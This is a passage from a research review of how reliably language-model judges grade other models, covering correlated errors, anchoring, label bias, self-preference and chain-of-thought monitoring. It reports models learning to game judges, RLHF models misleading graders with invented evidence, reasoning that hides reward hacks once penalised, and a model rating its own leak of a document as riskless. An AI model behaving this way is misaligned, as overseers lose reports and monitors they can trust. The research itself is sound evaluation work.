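When the correlation between judges' errors is φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

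Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But a separate test in which judges chose the better of two responses gave a similar result, about two votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more closely related among the most accurate models, including those from different companies, so choosing the best judges may leave fewer errors but make them harder to detect by voting.

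A single stronger judge can still limit the damage. In Wang's experiments, the largest Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training, while the others accepted 76% to 99%. The smaller policy's accuracy stayed at 33% under that judge but fell to 2% under the smallest judge Wang paired with it. Zhou treats capability as secondary because Qwen3-14B still accepted 77% of the trained errors, but Wang's results suggest capability affects how much harm the training does.

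### Anchoring

Qwen3-4B readily accepts wrong answers, even though it can solve 93% of the GSM8K problems when it reasons. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mismatch when models had to choose the better of two responses. Models chose wrongly on 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve themselves. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to about 95%. The models were often able to solve the problem but did not use that ability while judging.

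Zhou attributes this to anchoring, a term from psychology. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

Language models react to irrelevant numbers too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen low score for the earlier version. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average, by up to 0.7 points. The researchers tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, where neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning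 to ignore the earlier score reduced the overall effect. The experiment supports Zhou's explanation only indirectly, because the anchor was a score and not a proposed answer.

Seeing a verdict first can also influence human reviewers. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a machine's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Having a person approve a judge's verdicts therefore does not guarantee an independent second opinion.

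### Making the judge commit first

If the proposed answer pulls the judge towards itself, the judge should settle on its own answer first. Zhou compared three ways of using Qwen3-4B to judge the trained policy's answers:

- **Recompute.** The judge saw the proposed answer, with instructions to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if uncertain. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.
- **Commit first.** The judge still saw the proposed answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two. It could accept only if they matched. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.
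- **Solve blind.** The judge never saw the proposed answer, and the program accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's. This accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

The first two figures come from a sample of 128 problems, so the 1.2% is about one wrong answer, but the difference is far too large to be chance. A Llama judge also improved greatly, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers when it committed to its own answer first.

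The comparison changes more than the order of the steps. A judge in the recompute condition can give any verdict, while a judge that commits first has to follow a matching rule. In the Gemma experiments, the blind solver could also write up to 2,048 tokens with its reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256. Zhou's results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the benefit comes from removing the anchor.

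### A limit on false positives

The matching rule puts a ceiling on the judge's false positives. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer. The judge can accept it only by committing to the same answer, which means that the judge is wrong too. Therefore

FPR ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. If the policy gives 100 wrong answers and the judge solves 93 of those problems, it can accept at most seven of the wrong answers.

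The ceiling also provides a test for anchoring. A developer can measure s by having the judge solve the problems without seeing the policy's answers. If seeing those answers doesn't affect the judge's own, the ceiling must still hold. Zhou's recompute judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times the 7% that its solving accuracy allows. The instruction to recompute therefore failed, either because the proposed answers changed the judge's solutions or because the judge didn't base its verdicts on its own solutions.

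The 7% is approximate because it uses the judge's accuracy on all the problems, and the ones the policy gets wrong may be harder. Suppose a judge solves 93 problems out of 100. If the policy gets 80 wrong, the judge's seven failures can make up at most 9% of those. If the policy gets only ten wrong, the judge's failures can make up as much as 70%. High overall accuracy is therefore less reassuring when the policy is also good and tends to fail on the same problems.

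Actual false-positive rates are often well below the ceiling, because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, calculate the rate for a judge that solves a share c of problems with k possible answers. If its errors are independent of the policy's and spread evenly over the wrong answers,

FPR = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, would accept 0.3 / 3, or 10%, of wrong answers. With free-form numerical answers, there are so many possible wrong answers that the rate is close to zero, which helps explain how Zhou's judge stayed so far below 7%. The rate rises when the judge and the policy share misconceptions. If the four-option judge always made the same mistake as the policy when it was wrong, it would accept 30% of wrong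 answers.

Zhou also used the blind-solve verdict as the training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It also prevented inflation in all three Gemma runs where Zhou tried it, with Qwen3-4B as the solver. Accuracy did not improve in either set of runs, so the experiments show that the reward resists exploitation but not that the policy learns from it.

### When committing first fails

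Zhou's main experiment was unusually favourable to committing first. Because the policy could not reason, it solved about 20% of the problems, while the same model working as a blind solver solved 93%. In ordinary self-training, the policy could reason too. If the judge is the same model with the same resources, a match with its committed answer only shows that two samples from one model agree. The reward is then close to the majority-vote rewards of the previous section and can reinforce a common mistake in the same way.

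The method also needs answers that software can match exactly. Two correct programs may look entirely different, so a judge of code has to compare the candidate with its own solution less strictly. Zhou tested this with best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This involves no training, but the judge's errors have more influence as N grows.

Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself, while hidden tests measured whether they worked. With one candidate per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the judge could choose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points, although the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. On the same candidates, a Llama judge's acceptance rate was 11 points below the true pass rate with strict instructions and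 72 points above it with lenient ones.

Committing to its own solution first reduced the 8B Qwen judge's gap from 38 points to 23. It increased the 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's solutions were wrong.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same weakness with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight candidate Python functions in each of 12 rounds, and the two best from each round guided the next. Half of each candidate's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel then counted the candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

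One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. Most candidates also merged intervals with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge cited the line that caused this error as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own solution before scoring any candidate, the number fell to zero in both runs.

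On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, having the judge commit to its own solution first raised the number of undetected failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The candidate no longer influenced the judge's solution, but that solution accepted badly formed input, so candidates with the same fault matched it. One run ended with a population of programs that scored exactly as well on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

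Gozel suggests testing in advance whether the judge can solve the task. Opus 4.8 failed all three attempts at the duration task, and committing to its own solution first did not work there. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, so its perfect result on that task may partly reflect luck in which solution it committed to. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times. When it acted as an ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 candidates scored highly but failed the hidden tests, so skill at the particular task seems to matter more than general capability. The study covers only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to reveal a problem.

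A judge's average performance can hide how poorly it grades questions it cannot answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with human graders on reasoning, mathematics and finance questions. GPT-4o's agreement with the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on those it could not. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised the 0.21 only to 0.24, while a human-written reference raised it to 0.67.

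Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer, and nine instructed it to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, as in Zhou's recompute condition.

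## Judges that read the model's explanation of its work

A judge can commit to its own answer first only when the task has an answer short enough to compare, and many tasks don't. Suppose an agent takes forty steps to arrange a holiday on several websites. The judge has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked, and the agent's own description of its steps is often the easiest evidence to read.

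### The work and the account of it

The work is whatever the model produced or changed, such as a program or a hotel booking. The account is the text that comes with the work and describes it. It can be a label stating who wrote an answer and when, the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, a progress report, or a justification at the end. When a model books a hotel room, the hotel's confirmation is part of the work, while the model's statement "I have booked a room with breakfast, as you asked" is part of the account and can be false.

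Developers show judges the model's explanation because the work alone is often hard to interpret. A screenshot may show that an agent returned to an earlier page but not why, and some steps leave no visible trace.

Let J(w, e) be the grade that a judge gives to work w with account e. If the account changes from e₁ to e₂ while the work stays the same, the effect of the account is

J(w, e₂) − J(w, e₁)

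The quality of the work cannot explain this difference, because w is the same in both terms.

An agent's account of its work can be good evidence for a judge. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, and reports success after 90% of the completed tasks and 20% of the failed ones. It then makes 55 reports of success, of which 45 are true, so a report is right 82% of the time. A judge that believes every report has a false-positive rate of 20%. Now suppose training rewards the agent for the judge's approval, and the agent learns to report success every time. A report is then right only 50% of the time, and the judge's false-positive rate is 100%, although neither the judge nor the agent's work has changed. The reports were informative only because the agent reported success more often after completed tasks than after failed ones, and training can change that.

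### Labels that move the verdict

The simplest kind of account is a label. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In the prompt, the researchers put a label with an invented source or date after each text, then swapped the two labels and asked again.

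GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, and in 42% when the labels were swapped. The shift for Gemini was 16 points. Source labels also shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points towards an answer attributed to an expert and away from one of unknown origin. No justification from either model mentioned a label.

The researchers call these figures verdict shift rates, but they are net changes, not counts of flipped verdicts. If 35 verdicts in 100 moved towards the newer date and 5 moved away from it, the shift would also be 30 points, even though 40 verdicts flipped. The number of flips is therefore at least as large as the shift.

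*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives three of the shifts for the short stories, in percentage points. The last column gives the highest share of justifications that mentioned the label, across the three kinds.

| Judge | Towards 2025 over 1950 | Towards a human over a language model | Towards an educated author | Mentioned the label, at most |
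|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Gender labels had almost no effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points, and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects. This suggests that adding a sentence to the prompt is not enough by itself to produce a large shift.

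The justifications were a poor guide to what had influenced the verdict, sometimes citing details that had little effect and sometimes omitting ones that had a large effect. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its justifications, but ethnicity shifted its choices by only 3 points. It mentioned the date in 57% of them, and the date shifted its choices by 32 points. On the stories, the date shifted its choices by 29 points, but it mentioned the date in only 5% of its justifications.

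The test's format probably contributed to this. The prompt required judges to state their choice first and then give a brief reason, so the reason could not have produced the choice. A brief reason also leaves out most of what might have mattered. The low rates of acknowledgement are therefore weaker evidence about judges that reason at length before deciding. Several of the judges tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

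Some of the shifts on factual questions are defensible, because labels can be relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is likely to be out of date, an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown author, and the judge had no way to detect that the researchers had invented the labels. This defence is less convincing for short stories, where the judge can read the whole work and a date of 1950 is weak evidence of its quality. The defence also depends on the label being true, and a policy that writes its own label can falsely claim to be an expert by adding a few words.

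### Two summaries from one model

A judge that prefers texts labelled as a language model's work may be following the label, or the texts may be better. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran into this problem in the first experiments of *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Their judges often preferred a language model's summaries to those of older programs that pick out sentences from the document. This preference was often justified, because the model's summaries covered more and read better.

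They therefore had a single model write two paraphrases of one summary. They labeled one paraphrase as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional program, then changed the labels but not the texts. Any small difference between the paraphrases stays the same when the labels change, so it cannot explain a new verdict. Because the same model wrote both, neither text is meaningfully better, and a careful judge should usually call a tie.

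The judges were five small open models. In one condition, a judge saw the wrong labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the labels corrected. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts after the correction in 76% to 85% of cases.

Tapwal and colleagues then tried an evidence-first procedure with three steps. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone, and finally ranks them. With this procedure, the judges changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases.

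Part of the improvement came from ties, which leave no preference to reverse. On pairs without labels, the ordinary judges almost never declared a tie, while the evidence-first judges did so 82% to 94% of the time. But ties can't be the whole explanation. With another prompt, judges had to consider the same four criteria before deciding but didn't have to provide quotations. They declared ties on 71% to 84% of the unlabelled pairs, yet still changed their verdict in 76% to 82% of cases once the labels were corrected.

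The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. A slight influence can decide between two equally good texts, so the reversal rates are weak evidence about pairs in which one text is clearly better. None of the conditions repeated the question without new labels, so some judges may have changed their verdict simply because they were asked again. Compared with no labels, wrong labels barely moved the ordinary judges towards the text the labels favoured, which is hard to reconcile with such frequent reversals. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The advantage of collecting evidence first is large and appears in all five models, but it needs testing on stronger judges and on tasks other than summaries.

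The same study looked at rationalisation bias, the tendency of a judge to produce plausible explanations that cite something other than what determined its verdict. In cases where a wrong label had not changed the verdict, the researchers checked whether the explanation had still moved towards the label. For Mistral-7B, about 43% of explanations were closer in wording to a description of the label that the condition favoured than to the alternative. The figure was 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% or less for the other three models. An uninformative badge had a similar effect on the two susceptible models. Another program measured closeness by comparing numerical representations of the texts, so the percentages are better for ranking the models than for estimating how many explanations were false.

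Anyone who audits a judge only by reading its explanations can miss the influence of labels on its verdicts. A judge may explain a verdict by praising one summary's clarity, then give much the same praise to the other summary when the label changes. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so the problem is visible only when someone changes the label and compares the results.

### From human graders to model judges

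In the label studies, researchers wrote the account. During training, the policy writes it, and the update rule strengthens whatever wording earns approval.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration with human graders. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward predicts what people will approve, and then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The graders' false-positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and about 18 on programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming problems, the code itself became harder to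 check, so hiding the explanation would not have solved that part of the problem.

Later work found similar effects with models as graders. In Zhou's maths experiments, the grader accepted more answers, but accuracy did not improve. In the LeetCode experiments by Wong and colleagues, prose made up 10% of the text in cheating responses when training used no judge and 22% when training penalised whatever the judge flagged. However, prose barely correlated with the judge's mistakes on individual responses (−0.02), so the extra explanation can account for only a small part of the judge's decline.

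*Gaming the Judge* (2026) altered the agents' stated reasoning in 800 recorded web tasks but left every action and screenshot unchanged. This nearly doubled some judges' false-positive rates.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

A model's explanation can also lower its grade. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes they write openly that they are about to take a shortcut. Subtracting points whenever that happens is tempting.

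Suppose a programming task pays 1 point for passing the tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the training program subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The average rewards are

honest attempt: 0.3

shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

shortcut, not mentioned: 1

Training favours the shortcut that the model doesn't mention. Raising the penalty to 1 makes honest work score higher than a shortcut the model mentions, but an unmentioned shortcut still scores 1, so the penalty only discourages the model from mentioning the shortcut.

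This happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong.

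The 61% refers to words, not hacks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, as the suspicious features did. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end, a fall of only 10%. The hacks it didn't mention would have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. This is a rough estimate, because the features are only signs of hacking, but anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

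In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and separate from any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. By the end of the penalised run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks, so it remained useful as evidence, though less so than before.

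OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a monitor of the model's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as training doesn't push too hard against the monitor. Knowing when to stop is hard, because a model that has begun to leave things out of its reasoning gives the monitor fewer signs that anything is wrong.

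Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its content. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), researchers trained open models with a penalty for moving too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning stays close to the original behaviour and so avoids most of the penalty, while the hack earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty it incurs.

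### Hiding, distrusting or checking the account

The most direct remedy is to hide the account from the judge. The judge often doesn't need labels. For example, it can grade a short story without knowing who wrote it. If a date or source does matter, as it might for tax advice, the developer can supply it from a record that the policy cannot edit.

Hiding an agent's reasoning from the judge has greater drawbacks. In *Gaming the Judge*, the share of real successes that judges recognised fell by up to 13 percentage points when they couldn't see the reasoning, and they had more trouble working out what the actions were for. Hiding the reasoning also removes evidence of wrongdoing the judge could use. *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal reward hacking far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model,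 in this way.

A developer can keep much of this benefit by showing the judge that sets the reward only the work, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and alerts people without affecting the reward. This matches the lesson Google drew from its accident, which it gives as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even with this separation, penalties based on outputs alone may teach a model to write misleading reasoning, a possibility that Wong and colleagues mention, citing Drori and colleagues. People also need to act on the monitor's alerts, but if engineers respond to every alert by changing the reward until the alerts stop, they put the reasoning under pressure again, though more slowly.

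A second remedy is to leave the model's explanation visible but warn the judge not to trust it. In *Gaming the Judge*, altered reasoning raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27 points with an ordinary prompt and by 18 with a warning. For o4-mini, the warning reduced the increase from 7.5 points to 3. Letting the judge think for longer also helped only partly. Altered reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate by about 36 points when it had 1,000 tokens for reasoning and by 22 when it had 8,000.

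Across the remedies, the judges that became harder to mislead also missed more real successes, often by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly made the judges stricter and did little to help them tell real progress from claimed progress. Stricter judges may still be useful in training, since Tan and colleagues found that undeserved rewards do more harm than missing ones. They are less suitable for comparing two agents, because they may be less harsh on the one that leaves a clearer record of its work. Choosing a judge for its accuracy on the original runs can't replace these remedies, because judges with similar accuracy on those runs differed widely once the reasoning had changed.

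Asking the judge to reason through a list of criteria can make its verdicts easier to manipulate. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with repetition or made its tone more assertive, verdicts shifted towards it by 8 to 14 percentage points under the criteria prompt, compared with 4 to 11 under the ordinary prompt. They suggest the confident tone scored well on criteria such as fluency. The evidence-first procedure kept the shift to 2 points or less.

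That result favours a third remedy, in which the judge accepts a claim only when it can match the claim to an observation. If an agent reports that it booked a room with breakfast, the judge has to find breakfast on the confirmation page. The agent's account then helps the judge find evidence but doesn't count as evidence itself. This keeps most of what hiding the account would lose, but it requires more work from the judge and depends on three conditions.

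The observation has to come from a source other than the model's account. The procedure Tapwal and colleagues tested lets the judge quote from the source document or from the summaries, but a quotation from a summary proves only that the summary contains those words. The policy must also be unable to alter the observation. The web agents in *Gaming the Judge* could not change the pages they visited, but a programming agent may be able to edit the log that is supposed to confirm its report.

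Finally, the judge has to list what the task required before it reads the agent's report. Otherwise, an agent can truthfully report that twelve tests passed and leave out the three that failed, and a judge that checks each claim will find nothing wrong. *Gaming the Judge* tried a method of this kind, in which the judge first wrote down the key points of the task. It helped in some cases but less consistently than the warning, perhaps because the judge could still see the agent's reasoning when it decided whether each point had been met.

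## Whether judges favour their own work

Even with labels and explanations hidden, a judge is sometimes grading work it wrote itself. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. The obvious test is to show a model pairs of answers, one of them its own, and count how often it picks its own. If it does so in 70 pairs out of 100, it may favour those answers because it wrote them, or they may be better. It may also have misunderstood some questions in the same way when answering and when judging, in which case it would have accepted the same wrong answers from anyone.

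The remedy depends on why a model favours its own answers. If it favours them because it wrote them, a developer can use a different model as the judge. If the answers are better, nothing needs fixing. If the model misunderstood the question both when answering and when judging, the developer needs a judge that understands it, and hiding who wrote the answer would not help.

The claim that authorship matters comes largely from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, they found that GPT-4 could recognise its own news summaries, and that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers familiarity as a simpler explanation. Judges gave higher scores to text they found predictable, and a model usually finds its own text predictable. If familiarity is the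 cause, a judge can favour its own answer without recognising it.

### Separating bias from quality

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and programming questions, whose answers can be checked against an answer key or a set of tests. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges saw each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the verdict.

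The most informative questions are those that only one of the two models answered correctly. On maths questions of this kind, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. On factual questions, it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. If it is right on 96 of 100 such questions, it could judge correctly 96% of the time by always picking its own answer, without reading either. The 97% therefore mainly reflects how much better Qwen2.5-72B was than its opponents, some of which were very small models. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly favour themselves legitimately. That is true of the total, but the 86% matters more for training because it concerns the answers a judge needs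 to catch.

For tasks without an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answers with the score they get from trusted judgments, which were majority votes among three other language models. The difference is the model's self-preference. If a judge picks its own answers in 70% of comparisons and the trusted judgments pick them in 60%, its self-preference is 10 points. Models that reason at length also favoured themselves by this measure. However, a mistake shared by most of the three voting models would count as the truth.

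### Separating bias from repeated mistakes

Neither method distinguishes authorship from a repeated mistake. A judge that takes 7 × 8 to be 54 will accept 54 from any model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for this. They take a question the judge got wrong and have it compare its own wrong answer with a better one. Then they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. The part of the preference that depends on authorship is

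excess = P(picks its own wrong answer) − P(picks another model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge got three questions wrong. It picks its own wrong answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.6, and another model's wrong answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. Without the other model's answers as a control, the judge's self-preference would be measured as 60%. The control reduces that to 10 percentage points, because the judge would have made the other 50 points of error whichever model wrote the answers.

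The table shows some of the real results. The third column follows from the other two figures.

| Judge and task | Picked its own inferior answer | Picked another model's | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
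| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The last row comes from a repetition of the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own, the opposite of self-preference. All four tests with this set-up, two each for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, came out negative.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference and left 10.4%, although the paper's abstract can be read as if those shares were reversed. About half of the tests lost their statistical significance. The 10.4% average includes judges that were harder on their own errors, so it understates the bias of judges that favour themselves. On factual questions, seven of the eleven judges still showed significantly more self-preference than the control explained. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference than smaller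 ones.

Some of the estimates are rough; the figure for Qwen2.5-72B on maths, for example, rests on 20 wrong answers. Subtracting the control could also hide part of the bias if a judge favours text from related models and some of the control answers came from those models.

If the judge accepts a wrong answer during training, that answer earns the same reward whatever the cause. In practice, the correction mainly means that developers should worry less about whether a judge can recognise its own text and more about whether it can answer the question.

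### Yes-or-no criteria

Many evaluations now replace an overall score with a list of yes-or-no criteria, which should leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. Their measure is a ratio of false-positive rates:

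ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5.

For instructions about writing, most ratios were slightly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, 1.47, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53, so that result could be chance. For code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, with an interval from 17 to 25. Its verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio.

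A repeated mistake could also explain much of the ratio of 20. GPT-5's failures are all on problems it got wrong, while the other models' failures include many on problems it can solve. Pombal and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing outputs of similar difficulty. The ratio then fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands and to zero in the easiest. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all twelve judges, which doesn't show whether GPT-5 could solve the problem. Roytburg and colleagues' control would come closer to showing that.

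The researchers then used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote among five models and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100, which could change the order of the leading models. Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. The two Llama judges were stricter with their own failures than with those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

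Judges showed much less self-preference when they graded outputs against yes-or-no criteria than when they chose the better of two outputs. Self-preference rose with a judge's ability to recognise its own outputs, and was less closely related to how predictable the text was to the judge. This is some evidence against familiarity as the main cause.

### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to remove differences in quality before the comparison. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, and two other models scored the answers out of ten. Answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with others counted as equal, seeing each pair in both orders.

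The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer in both orders. From this they subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated answer in both orders when it had written neither. The extremes were

LongCat-Flash-Chat: 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307

Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229

Of the twenty models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Being good at judging did not prevent bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at choosing between clearly unequal answers, getting 87% correct, but it also had the strongest self-preference.

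The baseline cannot remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so any preference between them cancels out. It then measures only how often the judge's verdict stays the same when the order changes. A judge that prefers short answers and also writes them will therefore appear to favour itself, even if it treats every model's short answers alike. Such a judge is still unfair to models that write long answers, but because of their style rather than their authorship.

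Their remedy is to have the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four highly biased models. The bias fell by 70% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and by considerably less in the other three.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning substantially reduced harmful self-preference, especially in models trained to reason at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control and prompted ordinary models to reason step by step before judging, this did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

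### Leniency towards a model's own earlier actions

In most of these experiments, the judge receives finished answers as text from an unnamed source, but a coding agent often reviews its work in the same conversation where it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed a model the same action either as its own earlier turn or as part of the user's message in a fresh conversation. Because the action and the judge are the same in both cases, neither quality nor a repeated mistake can explain a difference in the ratings.

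In one experiment, models rated their own proposed fixes for real software problems, and tests showed which fixes worked. In a fresh conversation, a working fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. The chance fell to 92% when the fix appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones.

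In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve insecure code that it had written after following instructions planted in the files. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten, whereas source labels had large effects on some judges. The leniency depended mainly on where the action appeared in the conversation and whether the model had actually produced it. When the researchers put another model's code in the earlier turn, ratings separated working from failing code as well as they did in a fresh conversation. A developer who tests a monitor only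 on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem.

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the leniency, but moving the review to a fresh conversation avoids it. The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is still unknown.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own automation

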